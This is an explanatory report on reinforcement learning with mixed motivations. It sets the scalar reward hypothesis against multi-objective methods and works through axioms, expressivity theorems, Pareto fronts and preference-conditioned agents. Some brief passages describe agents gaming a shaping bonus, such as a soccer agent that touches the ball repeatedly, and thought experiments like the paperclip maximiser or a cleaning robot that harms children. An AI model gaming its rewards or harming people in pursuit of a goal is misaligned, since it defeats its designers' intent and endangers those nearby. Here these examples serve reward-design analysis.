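# Learning from mixed motivations with modest data: alternatives to a single reward signal

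## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions work best. After each step the agent receives a reward, a measure of how good that step was. Usually this is a scalar reward, meaning a single number, and the agent's only aim is to maximize the long-run total. People may not work like this. Someone cooking dinner may be hungry, curious about the recipe, fond of the friend who is coming and a little proud, all at once, with no fixed rule for weighing these motives against each other.

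People also learn many skills quickly, and the standard agent does not. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), an agent needed 390 million frames of play to pass the human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard Atari set, down from the 78 billion needed by its predecessor, Agent57. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) tested people and two well-known learning agents on 90 simple video games. In one game, people could finish within 500 steps, while one of the agents, Double DQN, took 100,000 steps to win four levels and did not reach the fifth within a million. All these agents started learning from scratch, which greatly affects how much the comparison can show.

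People may learn from little data because they want many things. Adam Marblestone, who used to work on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, offered a version of this idea in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He had what he called a hunch that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain and switches them on at different stages of development, whereas machine learning researchers have preferred mathematically simple ones. Testing this idea requires care because "motives" and "data" can each mean several things.

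### One number, step by step

A small robot forages for charge in a builder's yard and must avoid damage. Its state is its position and battery level. Its policy is the rule that picks an action, such as "go left", based on that state. After acting, the robot ends up somewhere new and receives a reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, writes the reward as a function R(x, u) of the state x and the action u, possibly with some randomness. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy, and the loop starts again.

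Suppose the designer sets the reward at +10 for reaching a charging pad, −20 for a damaging fall and 0 for everything else. The robot stands at a fork. The short path crosses rubble and takes one step, but one time in five the robot falls instead of reaching the pad. The long path is safe and takes four steps. The run ends when the robot falls or reaches the pad.

To compare the two, the robot needs a rule for rewards that come late. The usual rule is discounting, which multiplies each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

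$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The total G is the return. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17 (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). Discounting favours quick routes and keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. One can also read it as an assumption that the process will stop at the next step with probability 1 − γ.

With γ at 0.9, the short way is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and the long way 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the robot should go round. With γ at 0.6 the long way shrinks to 2.16 and the robot should risk the rubble. The penalty matters just as much. Had the designer written −3 for a fall instead of −20, the short way would come to 7.4 and win even at γ = 0.9. By picking that number the designer has fixed an exchange rate between damage and charge, perhaps without having any opinion on the matter. (The reward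 hypothesis, a disputed claim, holds that one number of this sort can capture every goal.)

The robot does not know these totals at first. It has to learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a situation under a given policy. For a robot that always goes round, the value is 7.29 at the fork and 8.1, 9 and 10 at the next three places. The first three steps earn nothing, but the values rise along the way, so an agent that follows them will pass up a small reward now for a larger one later. The part of the agent that learns and supplies these estimates is called the critic.

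A common way to learn them is to nudge the estimate for each place towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next place:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here s′ is the next state and η sets how far each update moves the estimate. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and η is one half. After the first trip, only the estimate for the place next to the pad has changed, from 0 to 5. After the second, the estimate for the place before it rises to 2.25. The fork's estimate stays at zero until the fourth trip, when it rises to about 0.46, against a true value of 7.29. Such slow progress on a four-step path with no surprises helps explain why learning can take millions of steps. The robot also learns none of this if it never tries the long way. An agent that always repeats whatever has looked best so far can settle on the rubble for good,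 so designers usually make it pick a random action now and then.

One remedy is to keep the reward as it is and give the robot a world model, a learned predictor of what will happen next. The robot can then use a single real trip along the long way to practise its hundred small corrections in simulation. According to Murphy, a main reason to learn a model is that methods without one may need a great many interactions to find a good policy, which is a problem when real steps are hard to obtain. A world model helps less with the rubble, because the robot still needs real crossings to find out that one in five ends badly. Still, a world model can save a lot of data with an ordinary scalar reward, and anyone who attributes people's fast learning to their motives has to take that into account.

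### Four things that "mixed motivations" can mean

The plainest meaning of "mixed motivations" is having several objectives. The robot receives a vector reward instead of a single number, with one entry for charge and one for damage, so reaching the pad yields (10, 0) and a fall yields (0, −20). Someone still has to decide what the robot does when the objectives conflict. The usual tool is preference weights, which set how much each objective counts. Any rule that turns the entries into one number is called a scalarisation. The robot need not be lifelike in any other way. Its objectives never vary with its condition, it has no curiosity, and damage is whatever the bump sensor registers.

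Suppose the robot's only objective is charge, but the reward it gets at the pad depends on how empty its battery is, from 10 when it is nearly flat to 1 when it is nearly full. This is a drive, a built-in source of reward whose strength may depend on the agent's internal state, as hunger does. The robot still has one objective and receives one number per step, but the same pad can give ten times as much reward in the evening as it did in the morning.

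A robot can also generate its own reward. For example, a robot with a world model can be rewarded for surprise, measured as the gap between what the model predicted and what happened. Surprise is one kind of intrinsic reward, which an agent computes from its own experience rather than from success at an assigned task. A robot rewarded only for surprise has a single number to maximise and no battery to keep charged. Its reward shrinks as the yard becomes familiar, but this reflects what the robot has learned rather than any bodily need.

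The fourth meaning, an innate drive attached to a learned concept, is easier to see in a person. Marblestone told Patel that he would feel shame if he pictured the AI researcher Yann LeCun listening while he described one of LeCun's favourite ideas badly. The shame is innate, but neither LeCun nor podcasts existed when it evolved, so a built-in response has somehow become attached to something the brain had to learn about first. The robot's version would be a factory-fitted alarm that at first reacts only to jolts but some weeks later goes off at the sight of gravel or the word "ditch" on a map. This requires only a single alarm of constant strength and no reward for surprise.

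People appear to have all four, which is probably why one phrase is used for all of them. From here on, "mixed motivations" has a stricter sense. It means two or more sources of reward that can conflict and that no fixed, precisely stated formula ranks in advance. None of the four guarantees this. The robot at the fork has two concerns but not mixed motivations, because the values +10 and −20 settle every conflict beforehand. The same is true of the robot with the two-entry reward once someone has written down its weights.

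### Four ways to count data

Data efficiency is how little experience or feedback a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Its meaning depends on which data one counts. The narrowest count includes only task-directed data, the experience an agent gathers while it is receiving the reward for the task on which it will be judged. A wider count includes every step, even free exploration. Human effort is a separate measure that covers both labels (people's judgements of what the agent did) and the work of designing the reward. One can also count prior training, which is everything the system learned before it saw the task.

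Here are invented figures for three robots that reach the same skill in the same yard.

| | Scalar reward, from scratch | Free exploration first | Pretrained, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-directed steps | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 500 |
| All steps in the yard | 1,000,000 | 2,050,000 | 500 |
| Human effort | an afternoon of design | two weeks of design | 20,000 labels |
| Prior training | none | none | 1 billion video frames |

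The exploring robot looks twenty times as efficient as the plain one on the first row and half as efficient on the second. A paper that reported only the first row would be accurate but quite misleading. Whether the second row is fairer depends on how many tasks reuse the exploration. If the two million exploratory steps serve only one task, they should all be counted toward that task. If they serve several tasks, each of which then takes 50,000 steps instead of a million, the exploring robot is still slightly behind after two tasks (2.1 million steps against 2 million) but well ahead after three (2.15 million against 3 million). People seem to benefit a lot from this kind of reuse. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) stresses that someone who has learned how a game works can apply that knowledge to arbitrary new goals, whereas a neural network would need substantial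 further training.

The pretrained robot is the one that resembles current practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions and scored players by action efficiency, the number of moves they need to solve a game the first time they encounter it. Data, time, computing and risk are all resources a learner might save, and the benchmark combines them into that one number, a choice the paper calls opinionated. The score includes moves spent exploring to find the goal, but not anything that happened before the first move, such as pretraining.

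By that measure, machines have overtaken people. The benchmark's human baseline is the median player in tests on about 500 members of the public. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model beat this baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average, in a set-up that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 100% by 17 November. So the slowness in the Atari figures is specific to agents that start from nothing. A model with an enormous amount of prior training can be quick in a new game, and the bottom row of the table shows what that training required.

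People also bring prior knowledge to a new task. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) altered a simple game to hide things players normally take for granted about objects and how they behave. Hiding some of these raised the time people needed from 2 minutes to over 20. In another comparison, people took twice as long on the second of two games with the same underlying structure, while a reinforcement learning agent, which had no such knowledge, took about 4 million actions on each. Comparing minutes of human play with millions of machine steps is therefore partly a comparison of learners with and without prior knowledge, and it cannot by itself show anything about motives.

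### Why designers look past a single precise reward

Designers had reasons besides data for the search. One was that reward is often sparse, meaning that almost every step earns zero. If the robot must choose correctly among four directions ten times in a row to find its first pad, random choices succeed about once in a million attempts, and until then the reward gives it nothing to learn from. The same problem appears in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, where games that are hard to explore, such as *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*, were among the last in which the agents passed the human baseline.

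The obvious cure is to add rewards for progress, but agents then start to collect these rewards without doing what the designer intended. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball. It may learn to touch the ball, step away and touch it again, indefinitely, instead of trying to win. A safe form of bonus assigns each state a potential Φ, such as closeness to the ball, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′. Approaching the ball then increases the reward and retreating reduces it. Over a whole run the bonuses add up to a constant, so the agent gains nothing by moving back and forth. But the designer has to know beforehand which states are promising, and supplying that knowledge counts as part of the human effort required.

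Sometimes nobody can write the reward down. Murphy describes agents that play the building game *Minecraft* on written instructions such as "shear the sheep to obtain wool". The agent has only images to go on, and one or even two frames may not show whether it has followed the instruction. The MineDojo project therefore trained a reward model on a large collection of videos with accompanying text, so nobody had to define shearing. The model compares the last several frames with the written goal and gives the agent a single number for how well they match.

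## Can a single number express mixed motives?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, thinks a single number can express mixed motives. His reward hypothesis, which Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates to 2004, holds that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. "Expected" means averaged over chance events, such as the robot's one-in-five risk of falling on the rubble.

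The reward hypothesis also has implications for intelligence. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) combines it with the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. On that definition, if every goal can be expressed as a reward, solving reinforcement learning would solve AI. Sutton gave the same definition in a conversation on AIhub. When his interviewer suggested that, on this view, an agent trying to maximise reward in a general enough setting would become generally intelligent, Sutton called that "not unfair".

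### The case for one number

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton defended the stronger claim in a 2021 article, "Reward is enough". They proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise the reward of an agent acting in its environment. The article's best-known illustration is an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to recognise pebbles, find its way to beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually found a company. The reward is trivial, and all the complexity comes from the agent's environment.

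They also wrote that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", as well as different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. In their view, methods built specially for several objectives solve special cases and seldom generalise, whereas a solution to the general problem also covers the special cases.

There are good reasons to think a single number can express mixed motives. However many concerns the robot at the fork has, it must either cross the rubble or go around it. If its choices are consistent, an observer can rank its options, and that ranking is nearly enough to assign each option a number. Critics who point out that people want many things must therefore also show either that no number can rank some set of wants correctly or that the number is a bad signal to learn from.

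### The critics' premises

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) concede, among other things, that a scalar reward is enough for an agent to acquire knowledge, to imitate and to develop a language of some sort. They start from the premise that most real tasks involve conflicting objectives. Even the squirrel in "Reward is enough" might be maximising its survival time or its offspring, or minimising its pain. Silver and colleagues can accept all of this, since they never denied that there are several objectives, only that the agent needs to receive them separately.

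The next premise is that adding objectives together loses something. A weighted sum can miss some of the best available compromises, and it cannot represent a lexicographic ordering, in which one objective has absolute priority and the others only break ties. A robot that gave absolute priority to avoiding damage would refuse any extra risk of damage for any amount of charge, and no exchange rate between the two produces that behaviour. But it is doubtful that anyone wants such a robot, since it would turn down a full battery to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a scratch. A very large penalty for damage gives nearly the same behaviour while still letting the robot accept risks that small. Other orderings make the premise harder to dismiss, as the formal results below show.

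Vamplew and colleagues reply that vector rewards are the more general case, because a scalar is a vector with one entry, so a learner that can handle vectors can also handle scalars, but not the reverse. They are right about the input to the learner. But if the rule for ranking vector outcomes is one that a scalar reward can reproduce, the problem can be stated with a scalar reward instead. Which approach is more general therefore depends on which rankings one allows, and has to be settled by theorems.

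Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but the animals it produces have hunger, thirst, pain and a need for company, with no master objective. They find no brain chemical that is a plausible universal reward (dopamine seems to signal the difference between expected and actual reward) and cite the researcher Steven Byrnes, who distinguishes several kinds of dopamine signal. They allow that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, may use something like a common scale for value, but the weights change with context, so that food is worth more to a hungry animal. This is good evidence that animals have many sources of reward, but weak evidence against a scalar reward. Changing weights are compatible with one number per step as long as the agent's state includes whatever changes them, as with the robot that gets more reward at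 the pad when its battery is low.

Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with a scalar reward could develop its own internal objectives, as animals did under evolution, but they think it more practical for designers to build the objectives in. That is sensible engineering advice, but by accepting the possibility they give up the claim that a scalar reward is insufficient in principle.

Their last premise concerns safety. An agent that will do anything for pebbles resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make more paperclips. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, makes the same objection to another example from Silver and colleagues, a kitchen robot that supposedly acquires perception, memory and social skills because it maximises cleanliness. The robot might instead get rid of every source of mess, including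 the pets and the children. This danger is real, but it does not count against the hypothesis, because a robot that did this could still be extremely intelligent. A vector reward would not remove the danger either, unless someone had included an entry for the children. Glukhov argues that such constraints have to come from outside the agent, and that someone must check them again whenever a new pet or child joins the household. This applies to vector rewards as well as scalar ones.

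One premise still holds up fairly well. An agent that receives its objectives separately can learn about each of them while acting on its current preference weights, then adapt almost immediately when the weights change. Silver and colleagues could reply that a scalar agent might do the same by observing the current weights as part of its state and practising under many settings, but it would need that practice. The premise is about what an agent can learn, which the theorems on what a reward can express do not address.

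### The conditions for a scalar reward

Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly when the reward hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a preference between prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible histories with a probability for each. They show that a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest step, can reproduce those preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth is new.

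| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two prospects, even if only to call them equal | Justice and mercy, for someone who cannot rank them |
| Transitivity | Preferences never run in a circle | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one leaves their order unchanged | A limit on average damage |
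| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst prospect is exactly as good as the middle one | No damage at any price |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | The reversal worked through below |

If the preferences break only the fifth axiom, a scalar reward still exists, but it may depend on the whole history. The reward for each step can be defined as the amount by which that step raises the value of the history so far. If the preferences break any of the first four axioms, no scalar reward can express them, even one that depends on the history.

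A scalar reward cannot always express a limit on damage. Suppose the robot should gather as much charge as possible while falling on no more than 10% of runs. Plan A brings in 7 units of charge with a 5% chance of a fall, and plan B brings in 9 with a 20% chance. The robot should choose A, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose it tosses a coin before each run and stays at home on heads. With plan A it averages 3.5 units and falls 2.5% of the time, and with plan B it averages 4.5 units and falls 10% of the time. The robot should now choose B, because both plans are within the limit and B brings in more charge. The coin toss has reversed the preference, which violates the independence axiom, so no scalar reward can express this ordinary safety rule. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that constraints of this kind do not always fit their notion of a goal, though one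 could just as well conclude that the notion is too narrow.

Bowling and colleagues are firmer about human irrationality. Psychologists have shown many times that people's choices violate the classical axioms, but Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goal is separate from how the person behaves in pursuing it. This distinction protects the hypothesis but makes it harder to test on people.

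Of the five axioms, completeness matters most for mixed motivations. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can encode only goals that do not involve incomparable or incommensurable values. If someone cannot rank loyalty to a friend against honesty, and does not regard them as equal either, no scalar reward can express their preferences. But motivations count as mixed in this report if no precisely stated formula ranks them in advance, which is a weaker condition than incomparability. A person's preferences might satisfy all five axioms even though nobody, including that person, could write the formula down. A scalar reward would then exist, but a designer who has to specify it by hand could not use it.

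### Several objectives, caution and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, took three familiar kinds of task and asked which of them a Markov scalar reward can express. The answer depends heavily on what "express" means. If it only means making one fixed policy the best, and that policy always picks the same action in the same state, a suitable reward always exists. The designer can give a reward of 1 for the action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other, but must then already know the right action in every state. Skalse and Abate instead require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones, because a learner in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy and the reward has to distinguish a mediocre attempt from a worse one.

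By that standard, a scalar reward can express a multi-objective task only if the task amounts to a weighted sum of the objectives. Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out maximising whichever objective is doing worst, counting how many objectives reach a threshold, and maximising one objective once another has reached a minimum. For example, an agent might be able to take one unit of food or one unit of water at each step, and want to keep the smaller total as high as possible. The right choice depends on which it has had less of, and the latest step alone is not enough to determine that.

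Caution is also hard to express with a single reward. Many people would take 5 for certain over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this with a utility that rises more slowly as the total grows. Skalse and Abate show that, when the discount factor is at least 0.5, a designer cannot produce the same effect by rewriting a Markov reward, because any new reward that ranks all conceivable histories in the same order gives the same returns, apart from a change of scale and a constant. This qualifies the claim in "Reward is enough" that a scalar can represent risk-averse utilities. It can if the agent's state records how much reward it has already collected, or in some special environments, such as one in which paths branch and never rejoin, but there the designer has to know the layout.

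Their third kind of task, which they call modal, concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example is the instruction "always be able to return to the starting point". A designer who knows the yard can express this easily by listing the pits with no way out and penalising the agent for entering them. But no single reward function gives the right ranking in every possible yard, and the attraction of reinforcement learning was supposed to be that the designer need not know the yard.

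Some tasks of all three kinds can still be learned by trial and error, and Skalse and Abate point to algorithms designed for them. The results count only against expressing the goal as a single reward signal.

### When objectives run on different clocks

Motives also differ in urgency. Vamplew and colleagues note that pain requires an immediate response while hunger can go unmet for hours or days. They conclude that no single reward could combine the two, but the arithmetic supports a more limited conclusion.

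Take an agent that wants two goods and can have only one. Ten units of good A lose half their value with every step of delay. Eight units of good B lose only a tenth. If both are available now, A wins by 10 to 8. If both are five steps away, the values are

$$10 \times 0.5^5 \approx 0.31 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 8 \times 0.9^5 \approx 4.72,$$

so B wins easily. (A delay of one step is already enough, at 5 against 7.2.)

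Now try to get the same choices from one reward and one discount factor γ. After k steps of delay the agent compares 10γᵏ with 8γᵏ, and the first is always 1.25 times the second. Different amounts do not help, because whichever good is worth more now is worth more at every delay. Letting the discount vary from step to step does not help either. By the fifth axiom, a step t placed before two futures changes the gap between their values u like this:

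$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,]$$

Since γ(t) is never negative, delay can shrink a lead to zero but cannot make it negative. In the example, however, the lead goes from +2 to about −4.4.

The reversal makes for bad planning. The agent orders B today for delivery in five steps, but if it can choose again when both goods are available immediately, it takes A. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing for ever has a total value of 1.00, working for ever 3.00, and playing once before working for ever 3.20. So the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow its situation is the same, so it plays again, and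 it ends up playing for ever, the worst of the three plans.

Pitis proves that this result does not depend on the particular numbers. Suppose that each objective and the combined objective satisfy the classical axioms, that preferences today about tomorrow's options match the preferences held tomorrow, and that the combined objective ranks two options equally whenever every separate objective does. Then the combined discount factor must equal that of each separate objective, which is impossible if they differ. If they are equal, a weighted sum works.

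Pitis fixes this by giving the agent memory. He adds one number per objective to the state and, at every step, multiplies it by that objective's discount divided by a shared one. With a shared discount of 0.9, the number for good B stays at 1, while the number for good A falls to about 0.05 after five steps. When the delivery day arrives, A counts for 0.53 against 8 for B, and the agent sticks to its order. The reward is again one number per step with one discount factor, and it is Markov in the enlarged state, so objectives with different discounts require a little memory but not a vector reward.

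Memory makes the agent consistent by giving its first preferences priority over all later ones, which is not obviously right. Pitis suggests letting old preferences fade gradually. In a version of the work example where the agent's tastes shift towards occasional play, the agent under one setting played once, worked for 14 steps and then played every tenth step. Judged by its first-day preferences, this plan was worth 3.105 out of a possible 3.200.

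### No best language for goals

The alternatives to Markov rewards have limits too. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared every pair of 17 ways to specify an objective by the policy rankings each can produce. They found none that was both more expressive than the rest and straightforward to optimise. Linear temporal logic, which describes goals with words like "always" and "until", can produce some rankings that Markov rewards cannot. But its formulas are either true or false, so it cannot put three deterministic policies in strict order in a deterministic environment. Rewards averaged over an infinite future ignore anything that happens only at the beginning. A reward machine, which switches between reward functions as events occur, has memory but cannot express some of the goals that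 linear temporal logic and average rewards can.

Vector rewards can express far more than a scalar reward if any function of the separate totals can rank the policies. But they may need a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state to reach their full expressiveness. For a yard with 100 positions and four actions, that is 40,000 objectives. A designer with three or four objectives gets only part of the advantage.

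### What a learner can get out of a sum

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward to a sentence and the preference behind it to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing until we know which behaviours it ranks above others, and many different rewards can express the same preference. They add that Markov rewards are popular more because they are convenient to compute with than because of how much they can express. For example, the update rule that passed value back along the robot's path works because each step's reward does not depend on the steps before it.

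Two rewards with the same meaning may therefore be very different to learn from, and the theorems do not address this. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, but leaves the effect of reward on learning for later work.

Suppose the designer wants charge and damage added with equal weight, so that the sum expresses the goal perfectly. On Monday the robot searches for a charging pad, finds none and uses 4 units of charge, for a vector of (−4, 0). On Tuesday it gains 6 units but has a bad fall, for (6, −10). Both sums are −4, so a critic that receives only the sum gets the same value for both days, although the robot needs to search better after Monday and step more carefully after Tuesday. If the designer later decides that charge should count double, the new scores of −8 and +2 can be calculated from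 the stored vectors without running the robot again, but not from the stored sums.

Vamplew and colleagues argue that separate objectives help people find out why a system misbehaved. People can see which trade-off the agent made and what a different one would have produced, whereas with a scalar reward they can see only that the chosen action had the highest value. The same information is useful to the learner. An agent that can read its battery gauge and bump sensor might work out the two parts of a summed reward, but it would have to use experience to learn something the designer already knew.

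## Learning with several rewards kept apart

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is based on storing the vectors. The agent receives a vector reward, and the designer can postpone choosing preference weights, even until training is over. Shelton's *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (2000) made an early case for this approach with a home entertainment system that senses who is in the room and picks a television programme. Because residents come and go, it helps to record which of them each reward came from.

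The usual alternative is to write one reward, train the agent, check its behaviour, adjust the numbers and try again. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call this semi-blind. Doubling the reward for electricity at a hydroelectric dam may not double the electricity, and the engineer who picks the numbers is making a decision about power, irrigation and floods that a government should make. They describe two studies of a mechanical clutch that had to engage both quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results, but the second tried several ways of weighing the two aims and found better policies than the first had reported.

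### Which compromises to keep

Without weights, an agent cannot rank all its policies, but it can discard those that are dominated. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

An agent that needs food and water might have three actions, with (food, water) rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. The first action is best for food alone and the second for water alone, but with equal weights the third is best, scoring 0.6 against 0.5 for each of the others. It remains best as long as the weight on food is between 0.4 and 0.6.

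If the third action instead scores (0.4, 0.4), it is still on the Pareto front, because each of the other two does worse on one need. But its weighted score is 0.4 whatever the weights, and the better of the other two always scores at least 0.5, so maximizing a weighted sum never selects it. A convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best one for every choice of weights. It needs all three actions in the first version of the example, but only the two extremes in the second.

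The agent could also toss a coin between the extremes. On average it then gets (0.5, 0.5), which beats (0.4, 0.4) on both needs. Hayes and colleagues explain that random mixtures of this kind, built from a convex coverage set, are enough for any rule that rewards improvement on each objective, provided that only the average counts. Each single toss, however, leaves one need wholly unmet. Suppose the agent's rule is to judge an outcome by its worse entry:

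| | Utility of the average outcome | Average utility of the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.4) every time | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Researchers call the first column scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, so only the average journey matters. If every late arrival brings a fine, each journey has to be good enough by itself. The second column also applies to patients, who may get only one chance at a treatment. The two columns always match under a weighted sum, so the distinction is easy to miss until someone tries another rule.

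In one of Shelton's experiments, alternating is plainly right. One source rewards a simulated agent for circling through a one-way door on the left, and another rewards it for circling through one on the right. An agent trained on the sum stays in one loop, because switching adds nothing to the total. Shelton instead gave each source an equal number of votes on the agent's actions and looked for a Nash equilibrium, a point where no source could do better by voting differently. The resulting agent picked a side at random at the junction and then went quickly round that loop. Hayes and colleagues object to treating objectives as voters, because one may matter far more than another and an equilibrium can be worse for all of them than some available alternative. The objection is a good one when the objectives belong to one person, but it has less force when they belong to residents with an equal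 claim on the television.

### One network for every set of weights

The simplest way to get a set of policies is to train a separate agent for each choice of weights, which wastes a great deal of work when the weights are similar. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, train a single neural network that takes the weights as an input alongside the state. For each action it outputs a vector of estimated totals, one per objective. Training goes like this:

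1. At the start of an episode, draw a set of weights at random.
2. At each step, usually take the action whose estimated vector has the highest weighted sum, and occasionally a random one.
3. Store the step together with its vector reward.
4. To update the network, draw a batch of stored steps and a fresh batch of weights, and pair every step with every set of weights.
5. For each pair, compute a target and move the network's estimate towards it.

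The stored vectors pay off in the fourth step, where one crossing of the rubble can train the network for many different trade-offs.

Earlier algorithms computed the target as the vector reward plus the discounted vector for the best next action under the same weights. Yang and colleagues' envelope update also searches the estimates made for other weights:

$$y = r + \gamma\,Q(s', a^*, \omega^*), \qquad (a^*, \omega^*) = \arg\max_{a,\,\omega'}\; \omega \cdot Q(s', a, \omega')$$

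Here Q is the network's vector of estimates, ω is the set of weights being trained and ω′ ranges over the other weights in the batch. The envelope update makes a good route found under one set of weights immediately available to all the others. Suppose the robot is training for equal weights on charge and safety, the latest reward was zero and γ is 0.9. From the next place, the route learned for equal weights is worth (3, 3), and the route learned for weights of 0.8 and 0.2 is worth (8, 2). With equal weights, the second route is worth 5 and the first only 3, so the envelope target is (7.2, 1.8), whereas the older update would give (2.7, 2.7).

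Yang and colleagues tested this on *Fruit Tree*, a branching maze with a different mix of six nutrients at the end of each path. With 64 paths, each the best for some set of weights, the envelope version scored 0.987 out of 1 for recovering these paths, compared with 0.914 for the older update. In a version of *Super Mario Bros.* with five objectives, it roughly doubled the average utility, from 163 to 321. The trained agent could also infer the weights behind a scalar score. On *Fruit Tree*, it took 15 episodes to identify the one nutrient that counted. It was less reliable on *Mario*, where after 100 episodes it gave the largest weight to the correct objective in only three of five variants.

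A network that receives the weights may still respond only weakly to them. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that received weights with two that did not, in *Tetris*, *Snake* and a team battle game. The field's preferred score is hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that the agent's solutions dominate, measured from a poor reference point. In the battle game, an ordinary agent without weights had a hypervolume of 1.33, compared with 0.37 for the agent that could respond to them.

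So they measured whether a higher weight on an objective led to more of it, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. In *Tetris*, all three objectives responded well, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.87. In *Snake*, the objective concerned with dying followed its weight almost perfectly, at 0.96, but the one concerned with corpses tended to fall as its weight rose, at −0.66, perhaps because of how they had designed the reward. One objective in the battle game barely responded. This check is worth running before steering an agent by its weights, because a high hypervolume doesn't show that each objective follows its weight.

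### Rules that need a memory

The update above adds the latest reward to an estimate of future rewards. This works with a weighted sum because weighting the rewards at each step and then adding them up gives the same result as weighting their totals. This doesn't hold for the worse-entry rule, so the agent has to keep track of what it has already received, as did the earlier agent that tried to keep the smaller of its food and water totals high.

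Vamplew and Foale (2026) give a two-step example in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal chance and leads to the same state either way. The agent then chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 4). If it remembers its first reward, it can always pick the other kind and finish with (4, 4), which is worth 4. If it observes only its current state, it picks wrongly half the time and averages 2. The standard remedy is an augmented state, which adds the discounted reward so far to the agent's observation. The extra memory is unnecessary if the agent always arrives at a given state with the same past reward, as in a fully predictable environment.

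Researchers had used augmented states, which include the running total of rewards, for years, but Vamplew and Foale point out a consequence that earlier work had overlooked. The agent must keep receiving rewards after deployment, even if it has stopped learning, because its policy depends on that total. An ordinary agent with a scalar reward no longer needs its reward sensors once it stops learning. For robots that learn to fold clothes or handle liquids, these sensors may include thermal cameras and motion-capture equipment, which few people have at home. In a video game or online trading, the requirement is easy to meet because the rewards are still available after deployment.

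Where real rewards are unavailable, the designer can train a reward model on recorded steps and use its predictions for the running total, though the agent can do worse as a result. In the two-step example, the model would learn to predict the average, (2, 2), for the first step, which doesn't help the agent with the second. Suppose the agent can also take a safe route that always ends in (3, 3). With real rewards it should ignore that route and get 4, but with predicted rewards it should take the safe route and get 3, because the other route now averages 2. A policy trained on real rewards and then deployed with predicted ones would choose badly, so Vamplew and Foale advise using the reward model during the agent's training as well.

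### Protecting the worst-served objective

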